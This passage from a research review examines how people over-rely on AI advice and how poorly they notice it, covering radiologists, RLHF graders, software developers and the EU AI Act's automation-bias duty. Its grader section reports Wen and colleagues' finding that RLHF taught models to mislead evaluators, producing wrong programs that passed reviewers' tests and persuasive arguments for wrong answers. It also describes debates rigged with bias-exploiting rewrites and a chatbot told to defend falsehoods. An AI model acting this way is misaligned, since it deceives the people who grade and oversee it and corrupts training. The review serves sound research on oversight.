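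Campagner and colleagues also measure cases where the AI influences clinicians too little. Their self-anchoring score divides the odds that a clinician keeps a wrong first answer when the AI is right by the odds that they drop it. A score of 1 means the two are equally common. Clinicians reading MRI scans scored 6.94, so they missed most of the help the AI could have given them. X-ray readers scored highest on the influence index, at 0.27.

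Experts may also be more critical of an AI's reading than of a colleague's. Breast screening programmes often have two people read each mammogram in turn. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, an AI replaced the first reader for some cases. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI rather than a person. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly found. By contrast, Sánchez describes an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

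A radiologist therefore cannot tell how much they rely on AI from a general rule that experts trust it too much. That rule would fit the mammogram readers in Dratsch's experiment but would be badly wrong for the MRI readers.

### Whether experienced readers know when it happens

These experiments are reasonable evidence that experience reduces over-reliance in some tasks, but they do not show that experienced readers know when they are over-relying. An experienced radiologist might resist wrong advice more often simply because they read mammograms better, and still be unable to tell which of their remaining mistakes came from the AI.

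Experience seems to help people judge the AI. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, Dusunceli Atman, Bozer Uludag and colleagues (2026) gave 20 trainee radiologists written descriptions of 15 invented breast cases, each with an AI estimate of the risk of cancer. When the estimate was wrong, the accuracy of early-stage trainees' recommendations fell from 77.3 to 45.3 per cent, while that of advanced trainees changed little, from 90.7 to 89.3 per cent. Advanced trainees' median confidence in the estimate was 5 out of 5 when it was right and 1 when it was wrong, compared with 4 and 3 for early-stage trainees.

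These advanced trainees resisted bad advice much better than radiologists with a decade of practice did in Dratsch's experiment, probably because their task was easier. The written cases already described what the images showed, and the wrong estimates were off by at least 33 percentage points. The trainees also rated only the AI. Like the intensive care doctors who refused the AI's doses, they could distrust an estimate and still be influenced by it.

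Confidence in one's own decision may be less sensitive to bad advice. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence* (Leroy, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 21 clinicians read children's medical notes and decided whether to refer each child for an autism evaluation. They made the correct decision 40.0 per cent of the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong and 62.5 per cent when it was right, but their average confidence, on a scale from 0 to 2, was 1.40 when it was wrong and 1.31 when it was right.

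These averages combine two groups that differed. Clinicians who had finished their training were equally confident in both situations (1.50), which was appropriate because they were also about equally accurate. The trainees were slightly more confident with wrong advice (1.25 compared with 1.12) and got all of those decisions wrong. However, the trainees made only four decisions with wrong advice, and the trained clinicians made six. Six of these ten decisions also concerned one child whose notes, through an oversight, still stated that the child had autism. The AI suggested otherwise, and only two of the six clinicians decided correctly.

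Cîrlig, Olaru and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, came closer to asking radiologists about their own reliance on AI. Ten trainees with up to a year's experience of breast imaging assessed 223 breasts without AI. Four weeks later they assessed them again, this time seeing both the AI's output and their own first reading. They changed the BI-RADS category in 216 of 2,230 readings and chose a reason each time. They credited the AI with 69 per cent of these changes, saying in 79 cases that it had pointed out something they had overlooked and in 70 that they had trusted it over their first judgement. The reasons for the other 67 changes were different or unclear.

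Cîrlig and colleagues did not check these reasons against the trainees' behaviour, but their figures allow a rough test. A trainee following the AI would tend to lower the category when it found nothing and raise it when it reported medium or high suspicion. Of the 210 changes made in those situations, 179 went in the AI's direction and 31 went against it. If changes that had nothing to do with the AI were equally likely to go either way, about 31 of the 179 would have happened anyway:

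share of changes due to the AI ≈ (179 − 31) / 210 ≈ 0.70

This is almost exactly the share that the trainees reported. The estimate may be too high, because a second look tends to move a reading towards the truth, and often towards the AI's reading too. If so, the trainees slightly overstated the AI's influence. Either way, nothing here suggests that they understated its influence on their categories, perhaps because their first readings were on the screen and they could see every change.

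The trainees were also willing to say that the AI had only reassured them. In another 325 readings, they kept the category and changed only their confidence, usually upwards, and in 271 of these they gave trust in the AI as the reason. Matching totals show good calibration, but they don't show that the trainees credited the AI with the right changes. Nobody has asked radiologists with ten years' practice the same question.

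## Graders of model answers and developers working with AI code

People who grade a language model's answers during training can affect everyone who uses the model, because the developer uses their grades to change it. If a grader approves a wrong answer without noticing the error, the model becomes more likely to give similar answers. A radiologist who accepts a wrong AI reading may harm a patient, but that mistake does not change the AI.

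### How a verdict becomes a reward

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People grade a sample of the model's answers, and the developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict their grades. The developer then adjusts the main model to get the highest possible scores from the reward model. If graders tend to approve answers that quote statistics, the reward model will probably score those answers higher, and the main model will quote more statistics, whether or not they are real.

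Graders who know which of their verdicts are doubtful could limit the damage from their mistakes. Suppose a company asks pharmacists to grade 1,000 answers about medicines, of which 200 are wrong. The pharmacists approve all 800 right answers and 30 per cent of the wrong ones, so 60 of the 860 approved answers are wrong. The company can afford to have specialists recheck 100 approvals, so it asks the pharmacists to pick the 100 they are least sure about.

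| How the company picks 100 approvals to recheck | Gamma | Wrong approvals caught | Wrong approvals still rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0 | 7 | 53 |
| By graders' doubts, low resolution | 0.22 | 10 | 50 |
| By graders' doubts, high resolution | 0.83 | 30 | 30 |

The lower gamma is close to the average for readers judging which texts they have understood, and the higher one matches the gamma for students making delayed judgements about word pairs. If the pharmacists are like the readers, rechecking what they doubt will catch only three more errors than rechecking at random.

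Even the better audit misses 30 wrong approvals, and the pharmacists felt fairly sure about all of them. If graders also feel sure about some of the wrong answers they approve, training would reward the model for producing that kind of answer. After several rounds of training, graders' doubts could become a worse guide to errors.

Judged reliance might help find these remaining errors. If the pharmacists could tell which answers they had approved only because the model's explanation persuaded them, the company could recheck those answers too, even if the pharmacists felt sure of them.

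Developers increasingly use AI systems as graders. However, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) point out in *Human-AI Complementarity*, a Google DeepMind study, that developers still use human judgements to train and test these graders.

### More convincing without being more correct

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) showed that ordinary RLHF could make a model's errors harder for people to catch. The study used two small models that were far weaker than today's. One answered questions about long passages by choosing between two answers and arguing for its choice. The other wrote programs to solve coding problems.

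Thirty-five people, mostly teachers, writers, editors and college students, had three minutes to decide which answer was correct, with the passage in front of them. Ten engineering and computer science students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run their own tests.

Training raised the share of outputs that people approved by 6 to 14 percentage points but barely changed how many were correct. The researchers trained the question-answering model twice, with one reward model based on verdicts about similar answers and another based on people's general preferences between chatbot replies.

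| Task and reward | Wrong outputs approved, before training | Wrong outputs approved, after | All verdicts that were mistaken, before | All verdicts that were mistaken, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, verdicts on similar answers | 41.0% | 65.1% | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% | 31.3% | 45.7% |

In the first row, people who had read the trained model's arguments were wrong more often than if they had tossed a coin.

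Reviewers put no less effort into checking the trained model's work. The people judging answers used their full three minutes both before and after the model was trained. The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Reviewers who judged their own independence by how hard they had worked would have noticed nothing wrong.

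The programs show how training can make a useful cue less reliable. In a pilot study, students had checked each program with two or three simple tests, so Wen and colleagues rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available. After training, some wrong programs passed every test a student wrote. They were also harder to read, so students depended more on those tests. It was reasonable for the students to feel surer when a program passed their own tests, because such a program is normally more likely to be correct, but training had weakened that connection.

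Evaluators also rated their confidence that each output was correct, choosing from 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent. On the questions, training the model led people to approve more wrong answers with 100 per cent confidence. On the programming tasks, training the model led students to approve more wrong programs with 75 per cent confidence and fewer with 100. Wen and colleagues suggest that the students hesitated to call any program free of errors because they knew the problems were hard.

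The researchers warn against treating these figures as true probabilities, because they had designed the students' pay to discourage answers of 50 per cent. A student earned $9 for a correct verdict given with certainty, $1 for a wrong one given with certainty, and $2 for saying they were unsure. Even someone who was guessing would do best to claim certainty:

expected pay for claiming certainty = 0.5 × $9 + 0.5 × $1 = $5

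Students who chose 75 per cent gave up money by doing so, which suggests that their doubts were real. But the results describe confidence only for wrong outputs, so they don't show whether students doubted wrong programs more than right ones.

The experiment also does not show how much the evaluators relied on the model. No group judged the questions without seeing the model's arguments, so the comparison shows only that the trained model was more persuasive than the untrained one. The researchers did not ask evaluators how much an argument had swayed them. When they trained models on actual correctness instead of simulated human approval, the models misled people far less often.

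### Judges with AI help

One response is to give graders an AI assistant. Jain and colleagues asked people recruited online, with no special training in fact-checking, to say whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were accurate. An AI fact-checker correctly judged 87.7 per cent of 1,918 sentences, while individual people were right 75.1 per cent of the time. But on the 280 sentences where the AI's confidence was lowest, the majority verdict of several people was right 71.3 per cent of the time, compared with 60.5 per cent for the AI. Leaving these sentences to people and the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy to 89.3 per cent.

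This arrangement uses the AI's confidence to decide where human judgement is needed. The researchers measured that confidence by running the AI 50 times on each sentence and counting how often its answers agreed. They found the confidence fairly well calibrated.

They then tested several kinds of help on the difficult sentences, comparing each group with people who worked alone. People who saw only the AI's search results and selected quotations were more accurate when the AI's own verdict was right (79.3 compared with 71.3 per cent) and no less accurate when it was wrong. People who also saw the AI's reasoning and verdict were about 85 per cent accurate when the verdict was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong, despite warnings in several places on the screen that the information could be misleading. People who saw just the AI's verdict and confidence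 also over-relied on the AI, although its confidence in these sentences was 62 per cent or less.

The best kind of help changed as raters gained practice. In a later round, when unaided raters had improved to 82.7 per cent on the full set, the quotations no longer made a measurable difference, and showing the AI's full output lowered accuracy on the difficult sentences. Raters who had correctly learned early on that the assistant was useful would have needed to notice the change.

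Because these raters gave no answer before seeing the AI's help, the results show over-reliance only at the group level. They also don't measure calibration. Raters could choose "Can't confidently assess", but the instructions discouraged it and the researchers scored it as an error.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, did ask judges how confident they were. The participants in their two studies were not experts on the questions and knew that the AI was usually but not always right. In the first study, 192 people gave probabilities for the possible answers, talked to a version of GPT-4 that answered about 75 per cent of the questions correctly, and gave probabilities again. Reading the AI's arguments for both answers beforehand made people more accurate when the AI was wrong, but gave no overall advantage.

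In the second study, people became more confident in the AI's answers, even the wrong ones, after researching them online. This is worrying for judged reliance because people who search and find apparent support will remember checking, but may not know that the AI's answer shaped what they searched for and which pages they believed.

A debate between two AI systems may give judges a better sense of what they know than a single AI adviser does. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), judges with differing beliefs about the claims gave their confidence before and after the AI's help. Their average Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 after a debate and worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 after advice from a single AI. Judges began slightly worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by always answering "50 per cent". Those who heard one adviser were clearly overconfident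 when they felt most sure.

Debates can mislead people as well. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people recruited online to each read one AI debate about a detective puzzle and name the culprit. In most of the debates, they had rewritten one side's arguments to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, for example by adding jargon, padding or a logical fallacy. This moved verdicts towards that side by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right. They had kept only rewritten debates that swayed at least one AI judge, so jargon or padding that wasn't selected this way might have less effect.

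These judges could not have had a first answer, because everything they knew about the case came from the two debaters. Their verdicts are better compared with the ones they would have given after the original debate, since it makes little sense to ask what they would have decided without AI.

After giving their verdicts, the judges also rated on a seven-point scale how much any bias they had noticed had influenced their decision. This is the closest any of these studies comes to asking about judged reliance. But the ratings cannot show resolution or calibration, because each person judged only one debate and the scale does not match the measured shift.

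AI suggestions can distort the labels that developers use to test a model. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 crowd workers did subjective text-labelling tasks, some with labels suggested by an AI. The suggestions did not make workers faster, but they made them more confident and moved their labels strongly towards the AI's. AI models then scored much higher against these AI-assisted labels than against labels from people working alone. On one label, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, was 0.56 higher. Because the tasks were subjective, the workers' extra confidence was not necessarily misplaced, but a developer could mistake their agreement with the AI for independent evidence that the AI is good.

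No published study appears to have measured graders' judged reliance by asking them how much an AI changed each verdict and comparing their answers with the actual change. Recchia and colleagues recorded people's probabilities before and after the conversation with the AI, which is half of the data such a study would need. They could have collected the other half by hiding the earlier probability and asking people what they would have said without the AI.

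### Developers who thought AI had saved them time

METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked a similar question of 16 experienced software developers: how much had AI changed the time their tasks took? *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the trial. The developers listed 246 real tasks on software projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and the researchers randomly chose which tasks the developers could use AI for.

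Before starting, the developers predicted that AI would cut the time their tasks took by 24 per cent. Afterwards, they thought it had cut the time by 20 per cent, but tasks had actually taken 19 per cent longer when they could use AI.

The slowdown is based on times that the developers recorded for each task. Each completed about 15 tasks, some with AI and some without, but never the same task both ways, so they had no direct comparison to learn from. Outsiders also wrongly expected a speedup. Economists predicted that AI would cut the time by 39 per cent, and machine-learning experts predicted 38 per cent. This fits Nisbett and Wilson's view that people explain their own behaviour with plausible theories that outsiders share, although the developers' estimates were less extreme than the outsiders'.

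The trial measured perceived speed, not reliance. A developer could know exactly which lines of code the AI had written and which decisions it had changed, yet misjudge how long the work would have taken without it. The two are still related, because judging either requires imagining the work without AI. The developers overestimated how much the AI helped, as ChatGPT users seem to have done, which is again weak evidence against the prediction that people will understate the AI's contribution.

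METR's 2025 result is no longer a good guide to whether AI speeds developers up. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, report a follow-up that began in August 2025 with newer tools. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18 per cent less time among ten of the original developers (confidence interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more) and 4 per cent less among 47 new developers (from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more).

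The researchers consider these estimates unreliable and probably too low. Some developers refused to join because they did not want to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of participants said they held back some tasks for the same reason, and these were probably the tasks on which AI would have helped most. Some also worked on other things while an AI agent ran, which made their time hard to record. The researchers believe that by early 2026 AI was probably speeding developers up, but they could not say how much.

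People's own estimates have meanwhile become much larger. In a survey of 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, the median respondent thought AI made their work three times as fast (METR, 2026). Median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR's own staff gave the lowest value estimates of any group. METR suspects that they had its earlier findings in mind, which would mean that knowing about an error can help people correct for it. But the staff may also have overcorrected, or done work in which AI was less useful.

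By November 2026, METR was also comparing AI models with one another. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a small pilot in which people had eight hours to make a program run faster, using one of two Claude models. Those with the newer Fable 5 worked 1.8 times as fast, taking about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot had no group without AI, so it does not measure how much AI helped overall.

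Such questions are hard to settle even with extensive access to a company's data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both METR and Anthropic were unsure how to interpret it. An individual developer with only their own memory of a few tasks has much less evidence.

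### What developers say they check

Developers also review code written by AI agents, which is closer to the pharmacist's task. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of 203 developers, 63 per cent said they compared such code with the requirements, and 56 per cent said they inspected the diff, which shows every changed line. Only 38 per cent mentioned relying on automated tests. Just 7 per cent said they reviewed proposed changes with a lot of AI-written code in roughly the same way as any others, and 69 per cent agreed that reading line by line could not keep up with the amount of code that agents produce.

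Reviewers in *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise said they checked AI-written changes differently, though not with more kinds of checks. They placed less weight on trust in the author and the author's explanation. Some said they asked an agent to explain suspicious logic or used AI to analyse the code, so their verdict on AI-written code could itself depend on AI.

Company records offer some support for these accounts. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) studied 300 million work events at 718 firms, including coding activity and calendar entries. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and included more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. This suggests that developers were not approving everything. But reviews could also have taken longer because the changes were larger or spent more time waiting, and revisions could have become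 more common because the code was worse.

These records and the surveys cover different people, and no study seems to have compared what developers say they check with what those same developers actually check. The GPs reported what they had looked at more accurately than what had affected their decisions. If developers are similar, surveys may be fairly accurate about whether they open the diff, but inaccurate about whether opening it changes their decision.

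### Signs of over-reliance in the record

Researchers can also look for over-reliance in people's behaviour, without asking them about it. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), 77 people, mostly students, used a chatbot to rank items by their usefulness for survival on the moon or in the desert, summarise a scientific article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had made the chatbot give plausible false information and defend it if challenged.

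They measured over-reliance by how much of this information reached people's final answers. For the ranking task, they compared each person's results with and without the chatbot. A browser extension recorded clicks, scrolling, typing, copying and pauses, and software grouped similar stretches of activity lasting 10 to 60 seconds. The researchers identified five patterns from these groups.

| What the record showed | People who over-relied more | People who over-relied less |
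|---|---|---|
| Copying (trip planning) | Pasted whole paragraphs, five or six times a minute | Pasted one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text |
| Start of the task (summary and trip) | Did not show this pattern | Read the task closely before using the chatbot |
| Consulting the chatbot (ranking) | Returned to it for each item | Read its answer, then ranked the items alone |
| Editing (summary) | Scrolled to prominent places and pasted long passages | Made small changes at particular points |
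| Pausing (ranking) | Hesitated, questioned the chatbot, then accepted its answer | Did not show this pattern |

The last pattern resembles monitoring without control, if the pauses were signs of doubt. These people may have sensed a problem, but they asked the chatbot that had made the error to resolve it. Only nine people showed this pattern, however, and questioning the chatbot was useless because it had been instructed to defend its mistakes.

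The participants also described their strategies after each task. One who over-relied heavily wrote that they had asked the chatbot for a list and ranked the items accordingly, so at least some people knew they were relying on it. Liu, Zhou and colleagues used these descriptions to help interpret the patterns. They did not test whether people who over-relied more also reported relying more, although they had much of the data needed to do so.

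A record like this has advantages for graders because it does not require them to write an answer first and does not depend on what they remember or are willing to admit. For example, a company could look for approvals that graders gave without opening the source and recheck those answers.

But these patterns are correlations, and each stretch of behaviour was assigned the over-reliance score for the whole task. The study therefore cannot show that an error entered someone's answer when they pasted a paragraph. Copying is also an imperfect measure of reliance for the same reason agreement is: a pharmacist may paste a sentence they would have written anyway. Behaviour that looks careful is not always a good sign either. After the model's training, the students who judged its programs for Wen and colleagues spent more time and wrote more tests, but approved more of its wrong programs.

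## The European duty to stay aware of over-reliance, and ways to meet it

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that the European Union's AI Act is the first EU law to mention a cognitive bias by name. It does so in its rules on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine.

### What the law requires, and from when

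Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the company that develops a high-risk system (the provider) must supply it in a way that enables its overseers "to remain aware of the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output. The Act calls this tendency automation bias and singles out systems that provide information or recommendations for people's decisions. Overseers must also be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system (European Commission, *Article 14*, text as of 27 July 2026).

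The provider can build oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the pharmacist's AI counted as high-risk, its developer would have to make awareness possible and the pharmacy would have to choose and support a suitable person, but neither article obliges the pharmacist to notice anything.

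The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the rules for high-risk systems, so they do not apply yet, but it left the wording of Article 14 unchanged.

| High-risk system | When the rules apply |
|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring and credit scoring | From 2 December 2027 |
| Products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | From 2 August 2028 |
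| Systems already on the market by then | Only if their design changes significantly afterwards |
| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030 in any case |

EU legislators explained that the technical standards and the national arrangements for assessing systems were late, which made compliance more burdensome than they had expected. They also softened a related duty on providers and deployers, who previously had to ensure that their staff had enough "AI literacy" and now have to take measures to support its development.

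### Two readings of the duty

On the narrow reading, a provider meets the duty by telling overseers that automation bias exists, perhaps in the manual or in an on-screen message. Laux and Ruschemeier see a considerable risk that providers will treat the duty this way. The wording gives this reading some support, because a "possible tendency" is a general fact about people. Compliance would also be easy to audit. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, imagine a checklist that includes whether someone has made the overseer aware of their tendency to overtrust AI. A pharmacy, for example, could meet that requirement by showing its overseers a ten-minute slide presentation.

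Laux and Ruschemeier favour a more demanding reading, under which the measures must make automation bias less likely in practice. They argue that Article 14 requires effective oversight, and that this requirement would mean little if nobody checked whether the awareness measures worked. They think deployers share the duty, because deployers control workload, training and working conditions, all of which affect the bias. On this reading, proof that automation bias had occurred could be evidence against the provider, who might face a substantial fine.

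Even the demanding reading does not require reviewers to notice over-reliance in a particular verdict. Suppose a course correctly teaches the pharmacist that the AI changes about 20 per cent of verdicts. The pharmacist can then say that it probably changed 20 of the last 100. That estimate is perfectly calibrated, but the pharmacist may still not know which 20 to recheck. The students who knew that memories fade, but ignored this when judging a single word pair, had a similar problem.

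The demanding reading would also be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier point out that awareness is an internal state, and that psychologists usually need many decisions to detect bias, so a single decision can rarely show it. They expect courts to depend on expert witnesses, who might examine what the overseers were told and check the time stamps for signs of inattention. Time stamps would be weak evidence on their own. The intensive care doctors took about 80 seconds per patient with or without advice, and the students who judged AI-written programs spent slightly longer on those that misled them more.

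### Teaching people about their own mistakes

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, tested a tutorial that was more personal than a general warning. They recruited 314 people online and analysed the 249 who passed every attention check. Participants answered logic questions, first alone and then with advice from an AI that was right two thirds of the time. After six questions, they estimated how many they had got right. They then answered four more, and about half of them received these as the tutorial, which showed the correct answers and explained any mistakes. Everyone then answered another six questions and made a second estimate.

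Of the people who took the tutorial, 87 had misjudged their first score. Their average error fell from 1.67 questions to 1.14, but their reliance on the AI did not change significantly overall. The table separates those who had underestimated their score from those who had overestimated it.

| | Underestimators (37 people): before | After | Overestimators (50 people): before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
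| Final answers that were correct | 73% | 55% | 46% | 51% |
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 68% | 70% | 60% | 57% |
| Switched to the AI's answer when it was right and they were wrong | 68% | 45% | 24% | 36% |
| Kept their own answer when it was right and the AI was wrong | 72% | 30% | 29% | 52% |

He and colleagues conclude that the tutorial helped people who overrated themselves and may have harmed people who underrated themselves. But the overestimators' improvements did not reach the researchers' corrected threshold for significance, while most of the underestimators' declines did.

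But much of this pattern might have appeared without any tutorial. People who underestimate their score on six questions have often been lucky, and those who overestimate it have often been unlucky. On a second set of questions, both groups' scores should move towards the average, which was 57 per cent across the experiment, and both did. The same problem affects the improvement in self-assessment, because the researchers left out everyone whose first estimate was exactly right. A fairer test is to compare everyone who took the tutorial with everyone who did not. When He and colleagues did this for the second set of questions, they found no significant difference in performance or reliance.

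The experiment also shows that poor self-assessment can make people rely on an AI too little. In the first set, when the AI disagreed with them, people who overrated themselves switched to its answer 32 per cent of the time, compared with about half the time for everyone else. A course that corrected overconfidence might therefore increase reliance. That would help people who ignore good advice, but Article 14 is about over-reliance.

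In *Beyond Awareness*, Cau and Spano (2025) told people how well they judged themselves. In their first study, 91 per cent of 128 people had been overconfident. In the second, 159 participants made 20 predictions about people's incomes without AI. They learned whether their answers were right, and whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. They then made 20 more predictions. Among those who still worked without AI, being told about their overconfidence was not enough to improve their accuracy or calibration.

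Other participants had AI help in the second round. Some of them answered alone first, then saw the AI's answer and its confidence. They became more accurate, and their confidence matched their accuracy better, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing too much with the AI's answers and its confidence.

A reviewer who copies an AI can be well calibrated without any self-knowledge. If about 80 per cent of the answers an AI marks as 80 per cent certain are correct, a pharmacist who always adopts both its answer and its confidence will be equally well calibrated. An employer who measured only the pharmacist's calibration could see an improvement even if the pharmacist had stopped making independent judgements.

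Neither experiment tested whether teaching people about themselves helps them judge their own reliance on AI. Ren tested something similar, using questions that made students reflect on ChatGPT's advice, but the reported figures cannot all be right.

### Explaining how the AI works

Explanations of an AI may help people see the limits of their own knowledge. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments on this. In the first, 149 German estate agents could either predict the listing price of each of four flats themselves or hand the prediction over to an AI without seeing its answer. A prediction counted as right if it was within 10 per cent of the listing price. Before starting, some agents saw charts of how the AI's predictions depended on features such as living space and year of construction.

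The agents were extremely overconfident. Those who saw no charts expected to be right 54 per cent of the time and were right 11 per cent. Those who saw charts expected 44 per cent and achieved 14 per cent, so overconfidence fell from 43 to 29 percentage points. They also handed 54 per cent of the flats over to the AI, compared with 41 per cent. The average error across all the flats fell from about €335,000 to €184,000, although it would have been €114,000 with the AI alone.

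The second experiment also measured resolution. Two hundred finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers had repaid their loans. In a preliminary study, people had predicted 81 per cent of the easier loans correctly and 46 per cent of the harder ones. The charts, now with written explanations, lowered confidence from 69.8 to 66.2 per cent for the easier loans and from 67.5 to 61.0 per cent for the harder ones. The gap in confidence between easier and harder loans grew from about 2 points to 5, which is an improvement but still far smaller than the gap in accuracy.

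The researchers found that this happened mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from the person's own. An estate agent who had never thought much about a building's age might see that the AI gave it great weight and start to doubt their own valuations. The researchers also acknowledge that explanations could wrongly lower people's confidence if the AI had learned a misleading pattern.

These participants decided whether to use the AI before seeing its answer, so they were not reviewing its output. Someone who becomes less sure of themselves may hand over the right cases. But a pharmacist who already has the AI's answer on the screen could respond to the same doubt by checking it more carefully or by accepting it more readily, and the experiments do not show which is more likely. Explanations attached to individual doses had no measurable effect on the intensive care doctors. Explaining the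 AI's general approach beforehand may work better, but researchers would need to test that on reviewers.

### Answering before seeing the AI's answer

Reviewers could also write down their own answer before they see the AI's. In an experiment described by He and colleagues, Buçinca and colleagues tried this and two other ways to slow people down: making them ask for the AI's advice and making them wait for it. These methods reduced over-reliance more than simple explanations did.

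Later results are less encouraging. Cau and Spano cite several studies in which people who answered before seeing the AI's advice became more accurate mainly because they followed the AI more often, whether it was right or wrong. The radiologists in Milan also abandoned many correct readings when they saw wrong advice afterward.

Answering first may still help reviewers notice the AI's influence, even if it doesn't reduce that influence. The investors and trainee radiologists whose first answers stayed on the screen described the AI's influence fairly accurately, at least as groups.

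The main drawback is time. If a pharmacist has 40 replies to review each day and spends two minutes writing an answer to each question first, that adds 80 minutes. Doing it for four replies, chosen at random by the software, would add eight. Over 20 working days, this would produce 80 verdicts with a recorded first answer. If the AI changed 16 of them, the pharmacist could estimate its influence as follows:

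share of verdicts changed = 16 / 80 = 20 per cent

margin of error ≈ 1.96 × √(0.2 × 0.8 / 80) ≈ 9 percentage points

That is accurate enough to distinguish a pharmacist whom the AI rarely sways from one it sways half the time. It would not show which verdicts changed among the other 720, and the pharmacist might work more carefully on the four than on the rest.

An easier option is to hide the AI's reply for a minute and then ask the pharmacist what they would have told the patient without it. Students judged their learning much more accurately after a delay, but this method seems to be untested on reviewers. It may help them less, because a pharmacist who read the AI's reply first has no earlier answer to recall. During a long delay, the pharmacist could also forget where an idea came from, as the writers did.

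### Feedback and planted errors

Weather forecasters learn from daily feedback, and a pharmacy could give reviewers something similar. For each of the 80 verdicts with a recorded first answer, the pharmacist would also say whether the AI had changed that answer. At the end of the month, the software might show that the AI had changed 16 verdicts and that the pharmacist had noticed only six of those changes. The totals alone could improve the pharmacist's calibration. Seeing the ten unnoticed cases might also improve resolution, if they had something in common, such as patients with kidney disease.

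This hope is reasonable because people in Adams and Adams's experiment became much better calibrated after seeing how well their confidence matched their results. But that feedback was about right and wrong answers, so feedback on reliance would have to be tested separately. A pharmacist could also learn just to say "the AI changed it" more often, without getting better at recognizing when it had.

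Airport security uses a different kind of feedback. Software adds the image of a weapon to the X-ray of an ordinary bag, records whether the screener spots it and then reveals that it was a test. A pharmacy could similarly plant wrong replies among the real ones, provided that the software stopped any planted reply that a reviewer approved from reaching a patient.

Researchers have already planted errors in experiments, and detection depended heavily on the kind of error. The intensive care doctors said they would stop most of the extreme doses, whereas even the most experienced radiologists in Dratsch's study misread more than half of the mammograms with wrong AI readings. A pharmacist's score would therefore mean little unless the planted errors resembled the AI's real errors.

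Missing a planted error does not prove over-reliance either, at least under the newer definition, because the pharmacist might have made the same mistake without the AI. Suppose 90 per cent of pharmacists answer a question correctly without AI, but only 70 per cent reject a planted wrong reply to it. In every 100 reviews, the reply accounts for about 20 of the 30 failures, and the other ten or so would probably have happened anyway.

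Planted errors could improve a reviewer's self-judgement, because a pharmacist who was sure a reply was correct and then learns that it was a planted error gets feedback that ordinary work rarely provides. But they could also damage it, because a pharmacist who catches nine out of ten may conclude that the AI has little influence on them. People can reject an AI's advice and still be swayed by it, as the intensive care doctors may have been.

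### Measuring reliance from outside

If reviewers are poor at noticing their own reliance, an organisation could measure it without asking them. Wrong replies that get past a pharmacist harm patients, whatever the pharmacist believed about the replies. Laux and Ruschemeier note that some measures, such as a lighter workload, can reduce automation bias without making anyone more aware of it.

In *Keeping an Eye on AI*, Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) judge oversight by whether it makes harm less likely and less severe. Reviewers could meet that standard without knowing when they are relying on the AI. The paper also recommends at least three layers of oversight. In its example, an AI looks for bleeding in brain scans, and a radiologist can correct its output for each patient in real time. At the systemic layer, people look for patterns across many cases so they can retrain the AI or change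 how staff use it. At the compliance layer, officers enforce legal and contractual obligations. A senior radiologist also audits decisions, and a clinical safety officer watches for changes in the AI's performance.

Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as signal detection, the problem of telling real warning signs from everything else. Applied to reviewers, this means counting how often they reject right replies as well as wrong ones. The standard measure is:

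sensitivity = z(share of wrong replies rejected) − z(share of right replies rejected)

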